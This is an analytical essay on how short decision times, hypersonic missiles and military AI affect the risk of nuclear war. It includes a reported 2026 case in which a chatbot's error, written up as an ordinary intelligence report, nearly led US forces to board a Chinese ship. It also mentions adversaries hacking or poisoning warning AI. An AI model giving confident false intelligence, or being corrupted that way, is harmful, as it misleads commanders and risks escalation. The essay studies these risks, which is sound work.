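The political scientist Rose McDermott argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) that people under time pressure rely on quick, emotional judgement when they most need to reason carefully. They also tend to neglect base rates, such as the one-in-a-million chance in the example above. Someone who hears that a sensor catches 99% of attacks may conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real.

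A plausible story can make an event seem more likely than it is. McDermott describes a study by Scott Plous in which people judged a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO to be more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. That is impossible, because the wars that follow such a conflict are among the wars from any cause. A missile warning during a confrontation fits a similar story, so it may seem more convincing than it should, even allowing for the crisis. McDermott also expects a strong desire for revenge after an attack, which could lead a government to retaliate before it has thought through the consequences.

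Much of the evidence comes from people who were not making real decisions about using nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that, in survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the forecast number of American military deaths rose. These participants faced neither a seven-minute deadline nor responsibility for the result. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI* (2026), McDermott says that most people, though not everyone, have such psychological biases most of the time.

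Petrov doesn't fit this argument well, because he had little time and relied partly on instinct. But McDermott grants that fast judgement often works well. She says weather forecasters predict rain well because they make many forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Warning officers get some practice of this kind from drills and minor alarms. A president gets almost none, and Chambers and colleagues found that senior advisers have generally neglected their part in such exercises since the Cold War. So the people with the least practice have to make the hardest choice, and more time would help them only if they used it to question what they had heard.

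### Can a leader afford to wait?

Pre-emptive wars are rare, which suggests that short decision times do not easily lead to war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack in 1967. Striking first also hurts a country politically by making it look like the aggressor.

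*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a higher count than Reiter's. It classifies 19% to 33% of 79 major wars since Napoleon as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. This does not contradict Reiter's figure, because it combines the two motives, and a state that attacks because it expects to be weaker in ten years does not have to decide within minutes.

Reiter's finding that pre-emptive wars are rare is also limited, because it is good evidence that fear alone seldom makes leaders strike but little evidence of how they would react to a mistaken report of missiles in flight. A government that fires on a false alarm believes the enemy has already attacked, so it is not weighing the political damage of going first.

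American war plans also suggest that flight time is not the main source of pressure to strike first. By the mid-1950s, when Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, American commanders already assumed that they should strike first if they learned an attack was coming, as the National Security Archive has documented. Kennedy drew back from this idea in 1963, when missiles had made decision times far shorter. He had just learned in a briefing that Soviet retaliation could kill some 30 million Americans even after an American first strike, and he concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us".

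The same logic applies to a leader who receives a warning. If enough weapons will survive an attack, the leader does not need to fire before it lands. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles, each with one warhead, which together carry roughly a quarter of its deployed warheads. It cannot move these missiles out of danger, so they create the seven-minute deadline. Submarines at sea carry several hundred warheads and can wait. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that they take 12 minutes to launch their missiles, compared with 2 minutes for the land-based ones, and on Blair's timeline they start firing only after Russian warheads have begun to land.

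A president who waited to launch would risk losing the land-based missiles but could still retaliate. Chambers and colleagues therefore see little pressure to launch early except in a massive attack on America's nuclear forces, which they consider extremely unlikely. They would still keep the option to launch early, despite the risk of a mistaken launch, because it makes such an attack harder to plan.

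Surviving submarines are not enough if nobody can give them an order. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications a government uses to fire nuclear weapons or keep them from firing. Chambers and colleagues see an attack on national leaders as the most worrying threat to decision time. Hypersonic weapons did not create this threat. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles from Russian submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, leaving no decision time. The best protection is a set of successors and command posts that an enemy cannot destroy all at once.

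Regional hypersonic missiles could also cause the kind of misunderstanding that Red caused by bombing Blue's radars. In *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare (2023) fears that a country might use them against radars or command centres early in a conventional war. The missiles' speed adds to the danger, but much of the danger comes from the choice of target, and an ordinary ballistic missile could cause the same misunderstanding.

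China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, so its leaders are under little pressure today to decide within minutes. If China loads its new silos and prepares to launch on warning of an attack, its leaders will face much the same deadline as an American president. Their position will be harder than the president's, because their warning system is newer and they will have fewer weapons to retaliate with if they decide to wait.

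## What do hypersonic weapons change?

Hypersonic weapons differ from ballistic missiles in the path they take. They spend much of the flight in the atmosphere and use the air to stay up and to turn. Their speed is not new, since any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres already flies faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound, and an intercontinental warhead comes down at about Mach 20.

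### What the air gives and takes

Hypersonic weapons are either boost-glide vehicles or cruise missiles. A boost-glide vehicle, or glider, rides up on a rocket much like a ballistic missile's, coasts briefly, falls back into the atmosphere and pulls up into nearly level flight. It then glides without an engine until it dives at its target. A hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that runs for much of the flight.

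A glider cannot get lift without drag. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, used test data to estimate that the HTV-2, the American prototype behind Tracy and Wright's flight times, produced 2.6 times as much lift as drag. Its designers had hoped for 3.5 to 4. A glider loses speed at a rate of roughly

**(*g* / *r*) × (1 − *v*² / 64)**

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), *r* is the ratio of lift to drag and *v* is the speed in kilometres per second. The second bracket is there because an object moving at about 8 km per second is nearly in orbit and needs hardly any lift. With a ratio of 2.6, a glider at 6 km per second loses about 0.1 km per second every minute. At 3 km per second it loses about twice that, so the slowing gets worse as the flight goes on.

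Much of the lost energy turns into heat. Tracy and Wright calculated temperatures of roughly 1,000 to 1,700 °C along the top of a glider moving at 5.4 km per second. The heating rate grows roughly with the cube of speed, so a vehicle at Mach 6 heats up about eight times as fast as one at Mach 3.

Turning also shortens a glider's range. In *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), Wright and Tracy give the example of a glider at Mach 10 that turns 30 degrees to one side and then back to its original heading. This moves its path sideways by only about 100 km but cuts the distance it can glide from 985 km to 565 km.

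A hypersonic cruise missile's engine makes up for drag, but it works only within a limited range of speeds. The engine, a scramjet, burns fuel in air that passes through it at supersonic speed in less than a thousandth of a second. It cannot start below about Mach 4, so a rocket must first accelerate the missile. Above Mach 7 or 8, ordinary jet fuel releases too little energy to produce useful thrust. Wright and Tracy (2025) point out in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* that these missiles therefore take longer to arrive than gliders or ballistic missiles with the same range. Their advantage is that they are light enough for fighter aircraft to carry.

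An older alternative is a ballistic warhead with fins or flaps that steer it during its final descent. The United States tested such warheads in the late 1970s and put one on the Pershing II.

| Weapon | Path | Speed | Where it can turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ballistic warhead | Arc, mostly through space | about Mach 20 at intercontinental range | Hardly at all |
| Manoeuvring ballistic warhead | The same arc, or a lower one | Similar to an ordinary warhead | In the final descent, by up to hundreds of kilometres |
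| Glider | Nearly level, at about 30–50 km | about Mach 20 at first for the longest-range types, Mach 5–12 for regional ones | During the glide and the dive |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | Powered flight at about 20–30 km | about Mach 5–8 | During most of the flight |

Newer gliders may outperform the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011. According to Breaking Defense, Tracy and Wright accept that better designs would change their results significantly. A lift-to-drag ratio of 4, for instance, would let a glider fly about 50% farther from the same starting speed. But it would still slow down, heat up and lose range whenever it turned.

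### Getting past missile defences

American interceptors meant for long-range missiles hit their targets in space, above about 100 km, and cannot reach a glider at 50 km. This gives the glider an advantage over an ordinary ballistic warhead, though ballistic missiles can also get past these defences by releasing decoys or arriving in large numbers. Russia already has far more ballistic warheads than the few dozen interceptors that protect the United States could stop.

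Defences that work inside the atmosphere, such as the American Patriot, have a better chance. To hit a swerving target reliably, an interceptor must be able to turn two to three times as hard as the target. Turning force grows with the square of speed, and Wright and Tracy's estimates for the best Patriot interceptor imply that it can reliably hit a glider only up to its own speed, about Mach 6. Air resistance slows a glider as it dives, so it would have to start the dive at about Mach 10 to remain too fast to hit reliably. If it first had to glide 1,000 km, it would need to start the glide at about Mach 13.

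Not every hypersonic weapon can do that. The American Dark Eagle has a reported range of about 2,775 km. Wright and Tracy estimate that it starts gliding at Mach 10 to 12, glides for about half the distance and has a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.2. According to their equations, even if it started gliding at Mach 12, it would slow to about Mach 5 before diving at a target at full range. However, a Patriot battery protects an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius, so a country could use Patriots to defend some bases and cities but not all of its territory.

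Weapons that get past defences can also strengthen deterrence. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a first strike left China with 31 of its 620 warheads, and that the United States had a defence that could stop 25 ballistic warheads but no gliders. Only 6 of the surviving warheads would get through if they were ballistic, but all 31 would if they were on gliders. If China struck first with all 620 warheads, gliders would raise the number that got through only from 595 to 620. In this example, gliders make retaliation about five times as strong and a first strike only 4% stronger.

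This supports the view that Russia's nuclear-armed Avangard is more stabilising than its reputation suggests. Wright and Tracy think Russia built it partly to fly under American defences. But a glider in a silo is as easy to destroy as any other missile in a silo, so it helps a country retaliate only if the glider survives. The United States is also developing an interceptor to hit gliders before they dive, which could start another round of building on both sides.

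### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

A conventional missile that arrives in minutes could let a country attack an enemy's command posts or missile launchers without using nuclear weapons first. Some American advocates recommend hypersonic missiles for nearly this purpose. *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses* (White, 2026), a task force report from the Atlantic Council, a research centre in Washington, lists targets to hit early in a war, including command and communications sites, air defences and the missiles that threaten American bases.

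That last group would include China's DF-26, a ballistic missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. An American attack meant to protect aircraft carriers could therefore destroy part of China's nuclear force, and Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. It would be the same kind of mistake as Red's attack on Blue's radars, with more at stake.

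Older weapons could do much of this. The Pershing II could have reached Soviet command posts within minutes, and cruise missiles have carried conventional warheads against similar targets for decades. But the Pershing II was nuclear, which made leaders reluctant to use it, and most cruise missiles are slow. A fast conventional missile avoids both problems, though it does not have to be hypersonic in the modern sense. In the 2000s, for example, the United States tested a manoeuvring warhead for a conventional version of its Trident submarine missile, with a planned range of more than 6,000 km.

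For now there are too few hypersonic weapons for a disarming attack. Firing just one at each of China's new silos would take about 350, and White says the first American ones are only now ready for service and cost more than traditional weapons. A small attack on command posts or radars, the kind Klare fears, is more plausible.

White sees an advantage in these missiles because they would add "another rung on the escalation ladder" below nuclear use. A president with a good conventional option may be slower to use a nuclear one, but may also be quicker to attack targets deep inside Russia or China. The missiles could therefore raise or lower the chance that fighting grows into a global war (g in the formula D × w × g + f), depending mostly on which targets American planners choose.

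### Which warhead, and where is it going?

Officers who detect a missile usually cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear. Gliders were partly an attempt to solve this problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States wanted to be able to hit terrorist groups anywhere in the world quickly with conventional weapons. But its long-range ballistic missiles carried only nuclear warheads, so Russia might have mistaken one with a conventional warhead for the start of a nuclear war. Wright and Tracy say that using gliders instead would reduce that risk.

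Recognising a glider reveals its type of warhead only if all of that side's gliders carry the same type. American hypersonic weapons are all conventional, so Russian officers who recognised one would have some reason to wait before retaliating. White recommends that the United States also consider nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles, partly because he expects the aircraft that carry NATO's nuclear bombs to become too vulnerable in the 2030s. Deploying such missiles might strengthen deterrence, but it would remove this reason to wait.

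Bombers, cruise missiles and many shorter-range ballistic missiles have carried both nuclear and conventional warheads since the Cold War, so uncertainty about which kind a weapon carries predates hypersonic gliders. Gliders extend that uncertainty to fast weapons with longer ranges.

Hypersonic weapons add more uncertainty about the target. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, radar operators can calculate roughly where an ordinary warhead will land. A hypersonic glider that starts at 6 km per second could turn towards targets across a region thousands of kilometres wide. That region shrinks as the glider slows. Tracy and Wright found that by the time a glider became too cool for newer American satellites to follow, it could travel only about 400 km further and 200 km to either side. That still leaves an area about the size of Pennsylvania, which could contain both an air base and a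 capital city.

Cruise missiles can also change course, and they are harder to detect. But they usually take hours to cover long distances, which gives officers more time to work out their targets. A long-range glider combines an uncertain target with a flight of half an hour or less. This combination is probably the clearest new danger from hypersonic flight, and it would matter most if a weapon aimed at an ordinary military base looked as if it might be heading for a country's leaders.

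### The record in Ukraine

Russia has used several of its new missiles in Ukraine, so predictions about them can be compared with results. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) covers what officials, scholars and journalists, mostly in NATO countries, said about four Russian weapons before and after their first use.

In 2018 President Putin announced the Kinzhal, an air-launched adaptation of a ground-launched ballistic missile. Specialists dispute whether it manoeuvres enough to count as a hypersonic weapon, and Tracy calls the label debatable in *Beyond the Hype*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview. Before the war, officials talked about hypersonic weapons as if nothing could stop them. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, told senators that "there is no defense against hypersonic".

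Russia first fired Kinzhal missiles at two supply depots in March 2022. Ordinary missiles could have hit the same targets, and President Biden said that using the Kinzhal made little difference except that it was "almost impossible to stop". A Patriot battery near Kyiv shot one down on 4 May 2023, and Ukraine reported shooting down six more on 16 May. The early interceptions used a type of interceptor that first entered service in the late 1990s.

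Many analysts expected the Tsirkon, also spelled Zircon, to do better because it is a true hypersonic cruise missile. Russia claims that it reaches Mach 9, but Wright and Tracy think a missile with this type of engine can't fly that fast on ordinary fuel. Russia probably first used it against Kyiv in February 2024.

| Missile | Type | First use in Ukraine | Reported interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
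| Kinzhal | Air-launched, adapted from a ballistic missile | March 2022 | about a quarter of attempts |
| Tsirkon | Hypersonic cruise missile | February 2024 | just over a third of those fired |
| Oreshnik | Intermediate-range ballistic missile | November 2024 | none reported in Tracy's study |

The interception rates come from a November 2024 report based on Ukrainian claims and may have changed since. By those rates, most of the missiles got through, but defenders stopped some of them, so the prediction that they could stop none was wrong. Tracy notes that Patriot did no better, and perhaps worse, against Iraq's primitive Scud ballistic missiles in 1991.

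The Oreshnik, a ballistic missile with six warheads and a range suited to targets across Europe, surprised people for a different reason. A treaty had banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range from 1988 until it collapsed in 2019, so few people expected to see one in this war. When Russia fired one at the city of Dnipro in November 2024, Ukrainian officials at first called it an intercontinental missile, and many reports called it hypersonic and stressed that it could carry nuclear warheads. The alarm soon faded. The warheads reportedly contained no explosives, the damage was limited, and an American official said the missile would not be a "game changer".

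Russia had fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine three times by 11 September 2026, according to *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026). A Russian lawmaker was then threatening a fourth attack in revenge for a drone strike on Sochi. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports a leaked letter from a Russian factory, which suggests that a guidance fault may make the missile miss by tens of kilometres. Such errors would make it a poor conventional weapon, and a missile aimed at a target near Ukraine's border might land in a NATO country.

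### Do weapons become normal once armies use them?

Tracy calls this pattern normalisation through use. In his theory, people expect too much or too little of an untried weapon, and its use in battle corrects those expectations. His example of an underestimated weapon is the UMPK, a cheap kit that adds wings and satellite guidance to old bombs. Analysts first took it for a sign of Russian desperation, but it helped Russia advance, and Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025. He finds a similar correction in the First World War, when soldiers who had dreaded poison gas came to see it as just another weapon.

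If Tracy is right, using a new weapon lowers one source of risk. Its owner becomes less overconfident and its enemies less afraid, so both have less reason to escalate. He does not claim that this always happens, and he makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which seemed even more unlike other weapons after their use in 1945.

The evidence is good on how these missiles perform against cities and depots, but weaker on nuclear risk. Ukraine's leaders never had to decide whether an incoming missile was about to destroy their nuclear weapons, because Ukraine has none. Nobody has used the Avangard in war. Tracy also relies on selected statements rather than a count of all of them, so it is hard to tell how widely the alarm has faded.

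The foreword to White's report, published in February 2026, calls the hundreds of hypersonic weapons that Russia and China have a "paradigm shift in modern warfare". White argues that the United States has fallen behind and that its slow cruise missiles cannot destroy mobile launchers in time. Simple arithmetic supports his claim about cruise missiles. A subsonic missile takes about three hours to fly 2,775 km, and a truck travelling at 50 km an hour can move 150 km in that time. If the missile took 20 minutes, the truck could move only about 17 km.

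But that argument applies to any fast missile, including ballistic ones. White's examples of Chinese "hypersonic strike capabilities" include the DF-21D and the DF-26, which are both ballistic missiles, so part of the gap he describes would exist without gliders. Wright and Tracy calculate that over 2,000 to 3,000 km, a glider that ends its glide at Mach 5 takes about 30% longer than a manoeuvring ballistic warhead on a low path. If the two warheads weighed the same, the ballistic missile would need a heavier rocket, which matters on aircraft and submarines.

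White's report discloses that makers of hypersonic weapons, including Lockheed Martin and RTX, helped pay for the project, and that White advises Lockheed Martin. This is a reason to check his claims, though it does not make them wrong. Experts also disagree about policy as well as engineering. Aerospace Corporation (2021) found that their views of hypersonic weapons depend partly on whether they think the United States should try to win an arms race or avoid one.

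## What does AI change in warning, targeting and command?

AI affects nuclear risk less directly than hypersonic missiles do, by changing what officers know, what they can hit and how fast they act. It could matter in early warning, the search for hidden nuclear forces, advice to commanders and the pace of conventional fighting. In each area, there are reasons to think AI would raise the risk of nuclear war and reasons to think it would lower it.

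There is little evidence so far. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) that nobody can yet test these arguments properly because armed forces have barely begun to use modern AI in nuclear work. In the most relevant real case so far, a chatbot's mistake in spring 2026 reportedly led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship.

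### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Computers have processed warning data since the 1950s, but the early ones followed rules that programmers had written. A machine-learning program instead finds patterns in examples. Engineers can teach one to recognise cats by showing it many pictures, some with cats and some without. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so they would have to use simulated attacks to teach a program to recognise one.

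Warning satellites have recorded thousands of missile tests and space launches, as well as decades of days without an attack. Engineers can use those records to measure how often a program raises a false alarm in peacetime. But the records don't let them measure how well it would recognise a real attack, or how it would behave in a war, when sensors are damaged and an enemy is using decoys. A good score on simulated attacks shows only that the program can handle the situations the simulation's designers thought to include. Designers tend to leave out things like the sunlit clouds that caused a false alarm in the Soviet system in 1983. An enemy could also hack the program, send it false signals or corrupt the data that engineers use to train it.

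However, a program that recognised launches faster would give leaders more time. On Blair's timeline, American warning teams report by minute 4 and the president has about seven minutes to decide. If AI brought the report forward by two minutes, the president would have about nine. Programs also don't get tired or angry. Horowitz adds that armed forces want their weapons to work and test them strictly, and that the difficulty of testing AI is already a major obstacle to its use in the American military.

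### How a human check can disappear

Nearly everyone who writes about AI in early warning wants a person to check its output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, can undermine that check. Horowitz describes experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

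Soldiers made the same mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes these deaths to misplaced confidence in the system used to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

A warning system that raises fewer false alarms can still be more dangerous if officers trust it too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system raises ten false alarms a decade and officers who know its faults believe one in 100. On average, they believe 0.1 false alarms a decade. A new system raises only one false alarm a decade, but officers have never seen it fail and have a one in five chance of believing it. The average doubles to 0.2. In this example, the new system is safer only if officers reject more than 90% of its false alarms.

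Training can help prevent too much trust in AI. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were especially prone to trust it too much, and that greater knowledge and experience reduced the problem. Too little trust is also a risk, because an officer might ignore a program that correctly identifies an alarm as false. But Horowitz thinks a little unjustified doubt could help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

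A government that trusted the program completely might also cut the number of watch officers, which might leave nobody in Petrov's position to doubt the next alarm.

### Finding 100 launchers

Bracken argues that AI can track mobile targets. This would matter most for nuclear missiles on trucks and in submarines. Drones could follow launchers on land, and seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Task Force Ocean, a project of the US Navy's research office, tried to build ocean data sets and train AI to track better than people do.

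Suppose Blue has 100 mobile launchers, and Red has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, ten survive. The chance that none survives is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. There is a 98% chance that at least five survive.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
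| 95% | 5 | 1 in 170 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In the table, even a 90% success rate against moving targets, which would be extraordinary, would almost never disarm Blue. Raising the rate to 99% would make complete success about 14,000 times as likely.

High success rates are hard to reach because an attacker must locate a launcher, pass its location to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moves. To succeed 90% of the time overall, the attacker needs a success rate of nearly 97% at each of these three steps. AI helps most with locating the launcher. Horowitz points out that the attacker would have to do all this against every launcher at about the same time, across a large country that was trying to hide them.

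The American war with Iran in 2026 suggests how hard it is to find hidden weapons, even with AI. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American and Israeli forces used AI to help them track and hit thousands of targets. Yet the war went on for months, with Iranians trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would not have months to search, and its drones might not last long over China.

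Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones have little room for batteries, and seawater blocks most radio signals, so a drone that finds a submarine can't easily report its position or keep following it. Horowitz thinks it would take a very large number of sensors to monitor even the British and Chinese submarines that must pass through known chokepoints. Faster progress in AI alone would not remove these limits.

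### When every launcher has the same flaw

The figure of 1 in 38,000 assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all 100 launchers use the same radio, and there is a 5% chance that Red has secretly learned to locate it and can therefore destroy every launcher. Otherwise, Red has the same 90% chance against each one as before. The average number of survivors falls only from 10 to 9.5, but the chance that none survives rises to about 1 in 20, almost 1,900 times as high.

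In the extreme case where all 100 launchers always share the same fate, there is a 90% chance that none survives and a 10% chance that all do. The average number of survivors is still ten. AI could make such shared failures more likely to matter because it is good at finding patterns that people have missed, such as a habit in how crews choose their routes. Blue can protect itself by using different radios, routes and types of launcher, and by keeping some missiles in submarines.

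A shared flaw can also make Red's system miss every launcher at once, for example if one kind of decoy fools its tracking program. In the radio example, even if Red knew it had a 5% chance of complete success, it would face about a 95% chance of retaliation. A sane leader would need a much stronger reason to attack at those odds.

Blue's leaders may see the 5% differently because they don't know what Red has discovered. They may respond by building more launchers, sending them out earlier in a crisis or preparing to fire on warning. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) argues more generally that technology influences the causes of war through its political and psychological effects, including on how states perceive the balance of power. Blue may see weapons that Red bought for conventional fighting as a threat to its nuclear forces. AI-aided tracking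 could therefore raise the risk of war long before it made a disarming attack sensible.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel. These include chatbots, which can search far more material than an analyst could read but sometimes give false answers with no sign of uncertainty.

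A few months later, during the war with Iran, such a mistake reportedly spread through the American military. CNN first reported it on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports, based on CNN's account, that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public sources and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI to write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, then sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

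The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers trust a standard intelligence report partly because they assume people have checked its contents. AI can now produce a report in the same format without anyone checking it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

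The military began preparing to intercept the ship. It called off the operation after officials examined the intelligence more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it and found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with discovering the use of AI, but Ynet and Schuler credit officials who re-examined the report. The Jerusalem Post is more precise about which of CNN's unnamed sources said what.

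| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| American forces planned to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of those sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | The other two |
| The report "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest came from, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Four sources broadly agree, so it is likely that something of this kind happened. The claim that it almost started a war is much weaker, because it is one person's judgement.

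Nobody boarded the ship or fired a shot, and even a boarding would probably not have led to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The *Yinhe* spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI.

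Several more things would have had to go wrong for the ship incident in 2026 to lead to global war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boarding had a 10% chance of leading to shooting between American and Chinese forces, the shooting had a 10% chance of growing into a serious conflict, and that conflict had a 20% chance of becoming global. The chance of global war would then be 0.2%. That is small for one incident, but three such mistakes a year would carry about as much risk as the 0.6% a year in the starting case of the formula D × w × g + f.

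The slow speed of ships also helped, because it gave officials time to reconsider before anyone reached the vessel. A president who receives a missile warning has about seven minutes to decide, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

### Can AI give commanders better advice?

Commanders may still be better off with AI, despite the ship incident. A chatbot can translate an intercepted message, search old reports or point out evidence against an analyst's theory, and a second program could check the first. But programs trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, so agreement between them may be weak evidence, as it was between the several American command centres that displayed the same false attack in 1979.

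Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association has a different concern, that commanders under pressure will receive lists of options written by a program and overlook more creative ones. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers spent days arguing about whether to attack Cuba before he announced the blockade. If a program had given them a list on the first morning, it might have included the blockade, but they might also have stopped arguing too soon.

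AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement, because they are too confident in themselves. That is plausible, but it doesn't help much if the AI error comes earlier, in a report that a leader has no reason to doubt. Officers who read about the Chinese ship thought they were reading ordinary intelligence and didn't know they were relying on a chatbot.

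### Fighting at machine speed

Armed forces adopt AI largely to act faster than their enemies. In the first four weeks of the war with Iran, American forces hit more than 10,000 targets, according to AI Frontiers. That is an average of about one every four minutes.

At that pace, if 1% of the targets had been wrong, American forces would have made about 100 mistakes in a month. In a war with China or Russia, one of those mistakes might be a radar that warns of nuclear attack or a launcher with a nuclear missile. Officers could still check every target. Spending an hour on each would have taken about 360 hours of work a day, which 45 officers could do in eight-hour shifts. But commanders might not wait for the checks.

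Speed might also frighten the losing side. A government that expects to lose its command posts or conventional forces within hours may prepare to launch on warning, or authorize local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks that hypersonic weapons could have related effects, but that AI adds the temptation to leave judgement to a program. Hurried decisions also rely more on the quick, intuitive thinking that McDermott worries about.

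AI systems on opposing sides might also react to each other in ways nobody intended. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs reacted to each other. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but two armies at war have no shared authority that could halt their AI systems. Kimball suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

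There are also good reasons to doubt this. Nuclear powers already plan for a quick defeat in a conventional war, and such a defeat would not destroy their submarines at sea. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance, so there is little need to use them at machine speed. The danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share command posts, because a fast attack on one also damages the other.

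### Who will take the biggest risks with AI?

Horowitz tries to settle these disputes by asking which governments would want to use AI dangerously. He argues that this depends on how confident they are in their second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state gains little from a faster but less reliable system and can keep its older procedures, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes may accept a higher risk of error to respond faster.

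Russia's plans fit this theory. Russia has been developing the Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. By contrast, when the United States was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of American bombers said he wanted a crew on board for nuclear missions. Horowitz expects automation to tempt North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more than countries whose forces are more secure.

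The theory also links better targeting to the danger of false alarms. If American AI gets better at finding Chinese launchers, China will be less confident that it can retaliate, so it may take more risks with AI in its own warning system. An American military advantage could therefore make a false alarm in China more dangerous for the United States.

But a secure force has not always made a government cautious. In 1979 the United States had missile submarines at sea and still kept launch on warning in its war plan. Conversely, China has a smaller and less secure arsenal, but its military may not be seeking AI for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 published AI-related requests from the Chinese military, and none sought AI for that purpose. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because China would probably not publish requests for its most secret projects.

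Horowitz adds that dictators may favour automation because they distrust their own officers. AI Frontiers predicts the opposite, since dictators hate to give up control, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch. Both could be right, because a dictator might use AI to remove the people between himself and the missiles while keeping the decision for himself. That would make his orders harder to disobey but also remove people who might notice a mistake.

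Horowitz argues that people go through three stages with a new technology, trusting it too much at first, then too little, and finally, with experience, about as much as its abilities justify. Union generals in the American Civil War trusted too little. They were slow to adopt rear-loading rifles that were ready for use, and their armies probably fought worse for it. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for AI in nuclear forces, because armed forces are then enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults.

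### The Soviet Perimeter system

The idea of letting a machine help to order a nuclear strike is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. According to most accounts, Horowitz writes, it would work in steps:

1. Perimeter detects signs of a nuclear attack.
2. It notifies the Soviet general staff and looks for a response.
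3. If there is no response, it transfers launch authority to local commanders.
4. It fires communication rockets that send the order to launch.

Specialists disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. On this account, it could remove national leaders from the decision, though local commanders would still receive the order. The United States also automated the delivery of launch orders, but a person had to start the process.

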